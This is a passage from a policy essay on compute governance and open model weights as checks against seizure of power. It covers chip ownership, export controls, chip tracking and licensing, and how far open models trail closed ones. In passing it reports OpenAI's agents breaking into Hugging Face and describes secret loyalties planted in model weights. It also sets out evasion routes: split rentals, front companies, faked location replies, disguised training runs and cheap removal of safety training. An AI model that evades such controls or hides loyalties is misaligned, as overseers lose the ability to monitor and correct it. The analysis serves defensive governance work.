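A government that saw a model as decisive in war would probably want to control it like nuclear weapons, with strict locks for everyone except the head of state. It would argue that there was no time to consult anyone else. That argument is much weaker for most uses of a model than for missiles, because waiting a day does little harm. Defence against a fast cyberattack may not be able to wait, but the key holders could approve a system for that purpose in advance, without giving the head of state the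 key to everything else.

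## Control through chips and data centres

Even the most secure storage doesn't help once someone has a copy of the weights outside it, but that person still needs chips to run the model. Controls on compute can therefore constrain a group that already has a powerful model and ignores every rule about using it.

### Why compute can be governed

Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the founding case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that compute has four properties that make it easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can copy almost for free:

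- **Detectable.** A large AI data centre needs a huge building and as much power as a city, so it is hard to hide.
- **Excludable.** A chip is a physical object, and a supplier can refuse to hand it over.
- **Countable.** An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and of what kind, can work out the most calculation they could do.
- **Made by few firms.** A government only has to influence a handful of suppliers.

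*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares chips with nuclear technology by number of manufacturers. Each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

These properties would help a regulator, but they also make it easier for one company or government to dominate the supply.

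### Who has the chips

Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of roughly 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a common unit because chips differ so much in speed. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at over two-thirds, which looks too high beside these figures.

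Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world's total. The rented part is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates, based on what US cloud companies own, that Chinese firms could be using anything from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. In a dataset of large AI computing clusters cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), about three-quarters of the performance is located in the United States and about 15% in China.

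The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with information from its *AI Chip Owners* about who supplies each developer.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
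| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | xAI itself, now part of SpaceX |

If Anthropic's leaders tried to use its models to seize power, Amazon and Google could switch off most of the machines the models run on. They would have to notice the attempt first, and Amazon would be acting against a company it has invested in. But nobody outside Google could do the same to Google's leaders, who control both a frontier developer and the chips it runs on.

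### Export licences

Export controls work from outside the chip. The US version has four steps:

1. The Commerce Department sets a performance limit for chips.
2. A seller who wants to ship faster chips to certain countries applies for a licence.
3. Officials consider who the buyer is and what the chips are for, and approve or refuse.
4. After delivery, the seller or the government may check that the chips are still there.

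The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. On 19 November 2026 it extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of smuggling (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The same rule removed a 2025 control on exporting model weights.

Smugglers get round the licences by buying chips through a company in a permitted country and sending them on. US prosecutors allege that several employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. The gap may reflect the scale of the smuggling.

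Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected, and the estimate assumes it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of world compute, but it is also roughly what xAI had at the time. Export controls have therefore kept China's share small, but they have not prevented someone there from assembling enough chips to run a frontier model.

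### Checks by cloud companies

A buyer who can't import chips can rent them from a cloud company. Cloud companies can limit this by checking who a customer is and who owns it, measuring how much compute it uses, and, if use passes a set limit, seeking official permission or closing the account.

Until November 2026, US rules generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. A new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the seller knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

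The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the limit is around 760 H100s. A customer could stay under it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. The customer could also set up a company in Dubai with no apparent connection to China.

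These checks concern a customer's nationality, and they don't restrict a US company's leaders or the US government. But a cloud company that records how much computing its customers use will also notice if a developer suddenly runs an enormous job that doesn't match any product or announced model, and a law could require the company to report it.

### Reporting thresholds and cheaper training

A reporting threshold makes developers tell a regulator about any training run above a certain number of operations. The developer adds up the calculations before or during the run and, if the total crosses the line, files a report and usually tests the model for dangerous abilities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set the line at 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law it passed later that year. The European Union's line is lower.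 It presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, about 32,000 H100s would need three months to perform 10^26 operations. Runs of this size were once rare enough to identify the few developers worth monitoring.

Better algorithms are weakening the threshold by reducing the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. RAND reported that this requirement halves every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold drop each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that recent gains are about sixfold a year. The table shows how many H100s would have to run for three months to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

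| Years from now | Halving every eight months | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 150 |

On the faster estimate, after a little over two years a customer could train that model with fewer chips than the November rule's limit.

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of how well its models predict text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many took far fewer operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would not have covered these models.

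backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is possible, but a threshold that catches only the top one or two models will probably miss their equivalents a year later.

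Regulators could lower the line every year, though it would then cover more and more ordinary developers. They could also measure ability more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks. For instance, it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. An outsider can count a company's chips but needs the company's cooperation to measure a model's loss, so a chief executive hiding a model could evade this limit more easily.

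A group's share of compute matters more for capture than the size of any one training run. A company with ten times its rivals' chips can still run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, even if everyone can use the same improved algorithm. But if the company keeps the algorithm secret, a sixfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to having six times the chips, and counting its hardware would not reveal that advantage.

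### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would make smuggling harder by having the chip help to prove where it is:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that should be across the border in Malaysia. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 200 kilometres away. If a smuggler had moved it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. Extra equipment can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so it can make a chip seem farther away but not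 closer.

The owner could still extract the secret key and use it to answer location checks from a computer left in Malaysia. The owner could also simply disconnect the chip, though the authorities would then at least know that one was missing. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, because a customer in Shenzhen can rent it remotely.

Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of location tracking built into hardware as "low" in 2025, but saw no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres. Work on location tracking has moved quickly since. Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). In March, the chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called such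 requirements "potentially infeasible". On 30 November, Nvidia announced new export control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Smaller cloud companies outside the United States will have to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

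### Licences that expire

A location check tells officials where a chip is but can't stop anyone from using it. An expiring licence could:

1. The chipmaker gives each chip an identity number and stores the licensing authority's public key inside it.
2. The authority signs a licence that lets one particular chip run for a certain time or number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down.
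4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows to a crawl until its owner loads a new one.

The owner can deliver the licence as a small file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. A smuggled chip would work only until its licence expired, because the authority would not renew it.

Someone could attack the scheme by resetting the counter, tampering with the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the signature, or stealing the authority's signing key. Stealing the key would be by far the worst, because the thief could license every chip. The millions of chips already in data centres would also keep working without licences, but they would soon be a small part of the world's AI compute if it grew tenfold in two years, as in a forecast cited by Barnett and colleagues.

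No country requires such licences. Part of the technology exists, since advanced chips already check signatures on the software that starts them up. But Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of a chip that restricts its own use in this way.

### Programmable guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a proposal for chips that could enforce many different rules. A secure processor next to the AI chip would monitor the instructions and data going in and out, and block anything that broke the current rules. A case around both would erase the secret keys if someone opened it.

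Suppose a rule requires approval to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The secure processors in a data centre would identify one another and keep a shared count of the operations in each training run. As the count neared the limit, they would request a signed approval and stop the run if they didn't receive one. A different rule could let the chips run only model weights with a specified fingerprint. Gomes suggests a milder version, in which chips log training runs and limit the compute available to any unidentified job.

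An evader could divide a large training run into many small ones that seem unrelated, or disguise training as ordinary use of a model. The secure processor would need to detect both without slowing everything down. It would also have to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time, and the TEE.fail attack shows how hard that is with today's hardware. FlexHEG is still a design, and Gomes lists older chips, attestation on a huge scale and civil liberties concerns among the problems it would have to overcome.

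The ability to update the rules is also dangerous, because whoever controls the updates can decide what every chip in the world may do. An update meant to stop unapproved training could also stop an opposition party from running any model.

### Back doors and kill switches

China raised this danger at the end of July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

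David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, denied that the company's chips had back doors or kill switches. He wrote that they should not have any, because hackers would eventually find and use them, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. His argument is strongest against a secret switch. Outsiders could at least study the design of a public licensing scheme, but a foreign buyer would still have to trust that the chip contained no second, hidden switch.

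The US had lifted its restriction on the H20 that July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. China may have been using the security complaint partly to help its own chipmakers, and by the end of 2025 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China. Whatever China's motive, the dispute shows a weakness in any on-chip control. The more power a government can exercise through a chip, the more reason other countries have to build their own chips, and those that succeed are no longer subject to the control.

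The main US bills don't go as far as a kill switch. On 3 December 2026, Faisal reports, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months and would also target remote access. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
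- **The Chip Security Act** would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce a year to act and lets it choose the kind of check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections, which could let those being inspected move incriminating items off the site before inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, though Rehman admits to having no legal background.

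China denounced the plan in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The three don't include the AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills Conner named as early attempts to create an emergency power over models.

The Overwatch Act's 30-day window would give Congress a say in decisions that Commerce now makes alone. Congress could block a licence that the president had granted to a favoured buyer, but it would get no new power to help a buyer whose licence the president had unfairly refused.

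### Who signs the licence

If chips run on expiring licences, the holder of the signing key can shut them down by refusing to renew, without sending a command. The effect on capture depends on who has to sign.

Chip licensing could give one government control of almost all AI compute. Suppose every advanced chip in the world needs a 30-day licence from the Commerce Department to run, except those held by the US military, which make up 2% of the total. A president who had decided to rule without opposition could order the department to stop renewing licences. Within a month, the licensed chips would stop working, and the military would hold almost all the working AI compute on earth.

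Such a move would wreck the economy, so a careful captor would be more selective. The department could let licences lapse for a newspaper, an opposition-run state and one uncooperative AI company, citing national security each time. The targets could sue, but their chips would stay off while the case was pending. A law could reduce this danger by making renewal automatic unless a court agreed to stop it. The chips would have to enforce the same rule, for example by accepting a court's signature in place of the department's.

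If the United States and China both had to sign every licence, neither could safely cut off the other, because its rival could retaliate within a month. This would protect each country from the other's head of government much better than a licence signed only by the United States.

It would also make hidden chips extremely valuable. If both sides stopped signing licences in a crisis, all the licensed chips would stop working, and the side with more unlicensed chips would have most of the compute still running. A hidden stock as large as Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips, which is 3% of the world's compute, could then make up nearly all the compute still running.

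Requiring two signatures also does little to protect people inside either country. Each leader could agree to approve whatever the other wanted to do at home, and their domestic opponents would have no signature with which to block it.

Suppose nine states hold signing keys and a licence needs approval from some number of them. Threshold signatures would make this technically simple, but the difficulty is choosing how many states must approve.

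| Approvals needed | States that can together license a captor | States that can together switch off a victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 of 9 | 8 | 2 |

Requiring more approvals makes it easier to stop a captor, but also easier to cut chip owners off unfairly. The number required could vary by decision, as Aarne and Petrie suggested. For example, two approvals could renew an ordinary licence, while a training run larger than any before it might need seven.

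If five of the nine states usually follow Washington, the United States in practice controls a 5-of-9 licence. Whoever can sign updates to the chip's software can also replace the list of approved states. At present that would be the chip's designer, such as Nvidia, and most chip designers are American companies that must obey US law. The nine states would therefore also have to control updates jointly and be able to inspect the factories, most of which are in Taiwan.

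Giving every key to a government also leaves none for the people a head of government would be trying to defeat. Some countries could assign their key to a court or a legislative committee, but a leader who had already taken over that body would also control the key.

### Proposals for an international authority

The most developed plan for multilateral authorisation is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would create an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, to check how each country regulates its frontier developers. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import the best chips. The plan would grow in stages:

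1. Give every advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a register.
2. Record each change of owner and audit chips at random.
3. Add security features to the chips themselves.
4. Use those features to check that countries are keeping to the agency's rules.

Auditors might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, without needing to see any of the company's data. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run.

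The early stages could help a good deal against capture without creating an off switch. A register that several governments could read would show whether one company or army was gathering an unusual number of chips. But the treaty's main penalty is refusing to sell chips, which hurts countries that import them. It does very little to countries that design them, so an agency that found the United States in breach would have nothing to withhold.

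Gomes also argues for a multilateral body with a role similar to that of nuclear inspectors, partly because poorer countries have so little compute of their own. No such body exists. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips, and China and the United States have nearly half of the regions where those centres are located. These two states would have to give up the most control for such a body to work.

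### Limiting a leader or protecting a lead

In principle, governments could stop anyone from getting too far ahead by legally limiting the share of the world's AI compute that any one company, agency or person can control. Inspectors could check compliance by counting chips.

In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a numerical limit of this kind for other countries, but not for the United States. Its AI Diffusion Framework would have limited each country in a large group, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips over three years. Google now has about a hundred times that amount. Anthropic supported the framework, arguing that keeping "America's AI dominance" depended on a continued advantage in compute. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

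Its replacement has the same purpose. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" in its mission (BIS, 2026). Its new licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. The bureau also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so officials close to the president can set the terms on which other countries get compute.

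If one country is going to have most of the world's compute, people who fear capture might reasonably prefer the United States, where courts, elections and a free press can still restrain a president or chief executive. China's leaders face much weaker checks. This is a reason to protect the American lead, but only as long as the American checks last. A later president who had disabled them would inherit the compute, the export controls and the tracking software.

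Controls on foreigners also do not limit concentration at home. The five largest owners increased their share from 63% to 71% while the United States was tightening its export rules. Their own spending probably explains most of that rise, but the rules were not designed to slow it.

A domestic cap would need careful design. A 20% limit on ownership would force Google to give up some of its chips but wouldn't affect OpenAI, which owns very few. A 20% limit on use would affect neither, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used less than a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A limit on use would be more relevant to capture, but it would have to be lower than 20% and include chips that a parent company could quickly reassign to its AI developer. A domestic cap would also slow the most productive companies and might let another country take the lead, so no government seems likely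 to adopt one alone.

Congress could start by requiring cloud companies to report their largest users, including government agencies and the companies' own AI teams. The reports should go to both parties' leaders in Congress as well as to an executive agency, because a president planning to seize power could conceal them if only the executive branch had copies.

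## Publishing the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls described so far. Supporters of open weights see this as a protection against capture, and their argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. So no provider or government can cut people off from the model.
3. So no small group has exclusive use of it.

Even if every step of the argument holds, the conclusion applies only to the published model. Someone planning to seize power would want the best model that exists, which is usually unpublished.

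### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled on 16 July 2026, is a good test of the argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, and that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the gap at perhaps three to five months.

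Moonshot then published the weights on Hugging Face, along with a technical report and some of the software for running the model, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms. In June, a letter from the Commerce Department had been enough to take Fable 5 away from every customer in one evening, but no letter could withdraw Kimi K3 once its weights were public.

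### Who can still be cut off

The first step of the argument, that publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over it, is sound. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this loss of control as permanent, because people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. The developer also can't alter or withdraw copies that users already have, which protects an opposition newspaper as well as a criminal.

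The second step is weaker, because few people can run a model of this size themselves. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so it would take 35 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold it. Most users therefore reach it through a hosting company, which can log their requests and close their accounts like any other provider. Users can switch hosts if one treats them badly, but a government can give orders to every host in the country.

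The US government has considered something like this. According to an Axios report quoted by Interconnects, in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to them without a licence. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

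Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the debate over open weights. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop the model. It argues that a ban would backfire because American researchers would lose access to the model while the rest of the world could keep using it. By mid-October the US government had not put the developers of Chinese open models on the Entity List. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences at the AI companies.

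A ban would do little against criminals, who could keep their copies or download new ones abroad. It would work best against organisations that obey the law and rent their computing from American companies, such as a newspaper or a state government that relied on Kimi K3 as a counterweight to the president.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. It takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The model hadn't got worse, but on this measure the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

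Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects gaps by subject. The table sets them beside the figures from Raschka and UK AISI.

| What the test measures | Best open model tested | Gap to closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Several | 4 months on average |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026, US open models only | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
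| Cyber, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| Assembling furniture from photos, September 2026 | Not named | About 7 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions. According to NIST, US government testers found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about six months behind in general but only four months behind in cyber, which doesn't match the pattern in the table.

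Kimi K3 was comparatively weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders.

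The best closed models have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench without its usual safeguards, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An opposition party with Kimi K3 would have had close to the best public model for writing software, but it would have been far from the best for checking whether someone could break into the party's servers.

### The lead that public tests miss

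All of these comparisons are with models the developers have disclosed, and most are with models on sale to the public. The gap that matters for capture is between open-weight models and the best model a company's insiders can use. Raschka notes that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after that. The public would see a three-month gap, but the insiders would have had a seven-month lead. If the company never released the model, open developers would soon catch up with its last public model. Raschka's chart would then show the gap closing while the insiders' lead grew.

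That is roughly the situation Mills' sources feared, with Anthropic and OpenAI employees debating whether to keep frontier models internal for good. Publishing an older model doesn't solve that problem, but open weights do limit how far behind everyone else can fall. If an open model can already find most of the flaws in an opposition party's software, the party can fix them before an insider with a better model tries to exploit them. Open weights help much less against an attack that only the better model could find.

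### The same weights on different numbers of chips

Two groups with identical weights can still differ enormously in what they can do. A rough formula gives the number of copies each can run at once:

copies running = chips × output per chip ÷ output each copy needs

If a group has enough H100 chips to hold Kimi K3, each chip can support an estimated 20 copies of the model. Kimi K3 is divided into 896 "experts" and uses 16 at a time, so each token involves about one weight in 56, or 50 billion weights. Each of these needs about two operations, which makes 100 billion operations per token. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but generating text uses chips inefficiently. Assuming it manages a tenth of that rate, each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 copies working at 50 tokens a second each.

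| Who | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| A university | 300 | 6,000 |
| A mid-sized state | 50,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 35 million |

The university's figure is the size of a cluster Princeton announced in 2024. The state's figure is roughly what the Biden administration's abandoned export framework would have let a country like Switzerland import over three years. OpenAI's figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

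The number of copies each could run depends on uncertain assumptions about speed, but the ratios between the three depend only on their chips. OpenAI could match the state with 3% of its compute. With 1%, which might go unnoticed among its other work, it could still run 58 times as many copies as the university.

A developer can have a model's weights and still lack enough chips to meet demand for it. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

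This disadvantage matters less when people use open weights for scrutiny and defence than when they use them to keep pace with a captor. Six thousand copies are plenty for checking a court's computers for flaws or reading every contract a ministry has signed. But in a race to design weapons or improve AI, a group with a thousand times as many copies can try a thousand times as many ideas.

The cost of running a capable model is also falling quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. A citizen with a home computer can run a model about as capable as last year's best, though probably only one copy of it.

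### Who pays for the next model

A published model falls behind newer ones, and the people who depend on it need somebody to pay for its successor. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, when it was 71 days behind the frontier. In 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through an interface. People could still use Llama, but anyone who had counted on Meta to keep publishing its best models had to find another source.

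Most of them would now have to rely on Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) found in April that Chinese developers had made the ten highest-scoring open models. According to Interconnects, they first decided to publish mainly for practical reasons, such as winning users and getting feedback. In July, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. That support may last, but a head of government who can encourage publication can also end it. nonplus considered heads of government the most likely captors.

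The United States can slow these developers without recalling published weights. Its November rule on remote access to chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing abroad. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said the rule closes "dangerous export control loopholes" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). American AI companies are also making it harder to train rival models on their models' answers, although Interconnects thinks such training contributed little to Kimi K3.

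EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not arrive until 2027, and that Moonshot could go from releasing a model every six months to every 12 months or longer. If Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed the best open model for a year after its release, its gap on Raschka's measure would grow from 64 days to about 14 months. Another developer, perhaps Amazon, might release a better open model before then.

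Publishing the weights also hurts the developer's business, because other companies can host the model and compete on price. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Interconnects agrees, because they reduce the profits closed developers can reinvest, but considers the effect good for society because it spreads power and gives people more time to deal with new abilities. Slower investment at the frontier would also leave open developers a smaller gap to close.

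### Licences and hidden loyalties

Weights usually come with a licence that sets out what people may do with them. Before Kimi K3's release, Forkast reported that the model's licence would require any company whose product passed 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's branding. Other licences are stricter and restrict how people may use the model.

A licence can't switch off a copy of the model, so it won't stop a criminal or a government that ignores the courts. But if the licence lets the developer withdraw permission, honest users such as hospitals and newspapers would probably stop using the model when told to, so a licence meant to protect against capture should be irrevocable.

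A secret loyalty would be a more serious problem. Anyone with enough chips gets white-box access to a published model, but researchers can't read a hidden instruction from weights as they could from ordinary code. Developers often keep the training data private, so outsiders can't search it for the examples that planted the loyalty. Retraining the model might remove the loyalty, but nobody could be sure that it had.

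This makes it very difficult for hosts to give the guarantee that the White House considered demanding. A company could test a Chinese model thoroughly and still be unable to promise honestly that it was safe.

Open weights do let everyone compare fingerprints to confirm that they have the same file, a protection that an interface lacks. A developer can't quietly give the opposition a worse version, as the corrupt provider did in the earlier example of the security firm. If one laboratory finds a hidden loyalty in the model, every user can learn of it.

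### What publication costs

Publication also gives dangerous abilities to everyone, and the developer's filters and bans don't apply to downloaded copies. The model's trained refusals remain, but people can remove them cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama model for under $200.

Some models have few effective safeguards to remove. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. In practice, weak safeguards can matter more than a gap in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol is much better than Kimi K3 at writing attack code, but its public version refuses many requests that Kimi K3 accepts.

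Open models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models trail the best closed models by months, and UK AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the closed models to repair their systems.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both are probably right about the organisations they have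 in mind, since most hospitals lack the engineers Hugging Face has to run a large model during an emergency.

Open weights also remove a possible obstacle to capture by a government. The War Department lost months of work when Anthropic refused to drop two limits. A department with a good open model could run it on its own machines and train away any refusal it disliked, and no supplier would be able to object or even know.

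### Making published models safer

Developers can reduce the danger by keeping certain knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights by filtering material related to biological weapons out of the training data. The models resisted attempts to teach them that material with up to 300 million tokens of text, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool.

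Those models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter removed. Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A general model can still be useful if its developer leaves out much of the literature on dangerous viruses, but it has to learn programming, and a model that can repair software will also know a lot about how to attack it.

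Other researchers try to make the finished model resist retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) then warned that tests can easily make such safeguards look more durable than they are. Gomes notes that in 2025 the UK institute still judged the available techniques insufficient because people could remove the safeguards within minutes.

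Neither method helps unless developers use it. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models NIST compared it with, which suggests that its developer may not have prioritized this.

### The open-weight paradox and the case for closed tiers

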